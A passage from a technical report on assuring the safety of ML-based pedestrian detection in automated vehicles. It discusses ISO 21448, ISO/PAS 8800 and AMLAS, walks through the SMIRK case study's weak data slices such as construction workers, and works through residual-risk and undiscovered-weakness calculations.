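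ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI components. It covers how to derive safety requirements, choose metrics and thresholds, analyse datasets for safety problems and collect data from the field. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable residual risk. Each project must therefore justify its own figures, and neither the 10% limit nor the 95% confidence in the sample requirement comes from a standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation among the recommended inputs for AI safety requirements, so a discovered slice could be included as either.

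AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more specific about the machine learning component. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model and derive data requirements from those. They keep separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and the verification data must not influence training. Finally, they test the model inside the whole system. The process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, including a log of erroneous behaviour.

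The term "slice discovery" does not appear in the definitions or clause titles of ISO 21448, the clause titles of ISO/PAS 8800 or the list of AMLAS evidence, so none of the three has a named step for it. The detailed guidance may still recommend it, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on safety analysis based on test results where such a search would fit. Gannamaneni and colleagues also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 and related work on cars, aircraft and railways emphasize complete data, usually judged against the operational design domain. The list of conditions that guides a slice search can therefore also help testers check coverage.

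*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this is not the case for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

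A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation and will replace the 2022 edition. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work. The committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's status page for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The listed scope is unchanged.

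### SMIRK: a published safety case with slices

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and published the complete safety case. SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, and a camera-based detector determines whether it is a pedestrian. To prevent ghost braking, a second network, the safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data. The operational design domain is deliberately small and excludes dusk. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds of up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

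The requirements include a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. The researchers checked the results on the whole verification set and on eight slices chosen beforehand, such as running pedestrians and children. They did not search for further slices, though they suggest that search techniques could help pinpoint weaknesses.

The verification images show three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The following miss rates come from the published counts. The rates for the construction worker assume that each person accounts for a third of the images within 50 metres, which is close to true because all three went through the same scenarios.

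| Verification images | Without the safety cage | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Person cut off by the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Children within 50 m | 0.15% | 0.81% |
| Construction workers within 50 m | under 0.2% | 8–9% |

SMIRK easily meets the requirement overall, but it misses 226 of the 1,031 people who are partly outside the picture. These cases make up only about 1% of the images within 50 metres, so they hardly affect the overall rate. It is unclear from the requirement whether the 7% limit applies to each slice or only to the total.

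Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice and show that the limit holds for them. More surprisingly, the counts imply that it does not hold for construction workers, of whom the complete system misses about 2,600 within 50 metres. Nearly all of these misses come from the safety cage, so this measure against ghost braking created a new weak slice.

The slice's name helped to hide this. Borg and colleagues call the slice "male pedestrians", and its miss rate over all distances is only 3.8%. But the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. In the internal test data, the only man wears business casual clothes, and the safety cage added ten misses among more than 67,000 images. "Construction workers" is therefore a better name than "male pedestrians", although a single simulated figure can't show whether the problem extends to other workers.

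The timing of misses also matters. Another SMIRK requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian at most once. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An assessor would need to know which limit the hazard analysis supports.

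In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but two encounters still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian starting 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The detector worked, but the car had too little room to stop. Four of the 25 encounters involved a construction worker. Even if those four were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, so they don't show that the misses in single pictures are harmless.

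### Pedestrian crossings and driverless trains

SMIRK took many of its requirements from the work of Gauerhof and colleagues (2020) on assuring pedestrian detection at crossings. One is that the component must perform as required in every situation the car may encounter within its operational design domain. No finite test can establish this directly, but a list of slices turns it into claims that testers can check one by one. Others concern the data. For example, each labelled box must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. Borg and colleagues made some other requirements more specific by replacing "sufficient" with ranges, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres. SMIRK inherited a way of structuring requirements, but its evidence on error rates comes from its own tests.

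The German project safe.trAIn applies similar ideas to a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes the aim to build a safety argument for an AI system that detects obstacles on the track. At the time, no safety standard covered the development of such systems. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates a method on one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. The method is to set goals for each known concern about AI, derive requirements that engineers can verify, and collect evidence that the component meets them.

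A weak slice would fit into this scheme as a verifiable requirement. However, the method is meant to demonstrate the absence of each concern, and a slice search cannot do this because it can show only that particular weaknesses are absent or small. Evidence about the track detector is also of little use for judging how well the system finds people on the track, which is the task of a different component.

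### Adding up the remaining risk

Suppose the retrained pedestrian detector misses 24 of 400 new people in dark clothing at dusk, so it meets the sample requirement. On 9,600 other new people, it still misses 480. The table uses the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for each miss rate.

| Pedestrians | Share of exposure | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Contribution at the upper bound |
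|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at dusk | 12% | 6% | 8.3% | 1.0 points |
| Everyone else | 88% | 5% | 5.4% | 4.7 points |
| Total | 100% | 5.1% | | 5.7 points |

The total stays below 6%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The shares of exposure are also estimates, so a careful safety case would include the sum for a range of plausible shares. If dark clothing at dusk made up 20% of exposure, the total would rise to almost exactly 6%.

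Even a perfect retest leaves some risk. If the detector missed none of the 400 people, the upper bound p would follow from

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.75%.

If a fleet met a million such people, up to 7,500 misses would be compatible with this result. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 people without a miss. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 400 pictures showed only 40 people, with ten nearly identical pictures of each, they could provide little more evidence than 40 tests, for which the bound is 7.2%.

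A miss rate for single pictures does not determine an accident rate, which also depends on whether the detector misses the same people in successive pictures. If a detector misses 30% of people in single pictures and its misses are independent from one picture to the next, the chance of missing someone in ten pictures in a row is about six in a million. If it misses the same people every time, the chance stays at 30%. Testers can distinguish these cases only by following each person through a sequence. SMIRK's safety cage tends towards the second case, because once it has rejected an object, it continues to reject it.

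To relate the slice to a limit on accidents per kilometre, the team has to multiply several rates. Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian in its path once every 10,000 km, 12% of these pedestrians wear dark clothing at dusk, the camera misses 6% of that group throughout the approach, and the lidar misses 5% of those the camera missed. This gives one undetected person every 28 million km. But if the conditions that hide people from the camera also make the lidar miss half of them, the figure becomes one every 2.8 million km. The team therefore has to measure the lidar's miss rate on the people the camera missed, rather than use the lidar's average miss rate.

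### Weaknesses that nobody has found

The sum has no separate term for a weakness that nobody has discovered. Suppose that 50 of the 9,600 other pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses 30 of them. These misses add only 0.3 percentage points to the average miss rate for "everyone else". Near a hospital where 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, misses at the same rate would add 3 points. Traffic data can't correct for this if nobody knows that wheelchairs matter. A condition that never occurs in the test data, such as heavy snow, doesn't affect the average at all.

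Developers may respond that they searched for more weak slices and found none. The value of that evidence depends on how often the search finds weaknesses that exist. A team can estimate this rate by planting weaknesses of the size and severity that would matter for safety. If the search finds 16 of 20 planted weaknesses, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a lower 95% bound of about 60%.

Suppose the team had put the chance that one such weakness remained at 50%, and otherwise expected none. If a search with 80% sensitivity then finds nothing, that chance falls to 17%, but with 60% sensitivity it falls only to 29%. Both figures assume that real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones. PlaneSpot, the best method in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, recovered only 48% of the planted groups in COCO photographs. A team should therefore measure the sensitivity of its own search on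 its own data.

The overlap between separate searches can also help estimate how many weaknesses remain. Borg and colleagues used this method, called capture-recapture, when several reviewers independently inspected their requirements. A team could apply it to slices. If one search finds 12 confirmed weaknesses, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The searches have found 16 of these, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy weaknesses, as two methods that cluster the same embedding probably would. The method also requires the team to merge duplicate slices before counting.

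Monitoring cars in use provides evidence that doesn't depend on the test set. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes field data collection and repeated evaluation of the safety argument. But a detector doesn't log the pedestrians it misses, so someone has to infer each miss from another sensor, a driver's sudden braking or a collision. Suppose a fleet meets 10 million pedestrians a month, one in 100,000 belongs to an undiscovered slice, and the detector misses 60% of those, or 60 pedestrians a month. If only one miss in twenty produces such evidence, engineers would see three a month and would have to recognise that they share a condition.

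Saving a random sample of ordinary encounters as well would let the engineers estimate how often the same condition occurs without a miss and check whether the 12% exposure figure still holds. If the share were 20% in winter recordings, the team could update the sum before any accident and decide whether to restrict driving at dusk.
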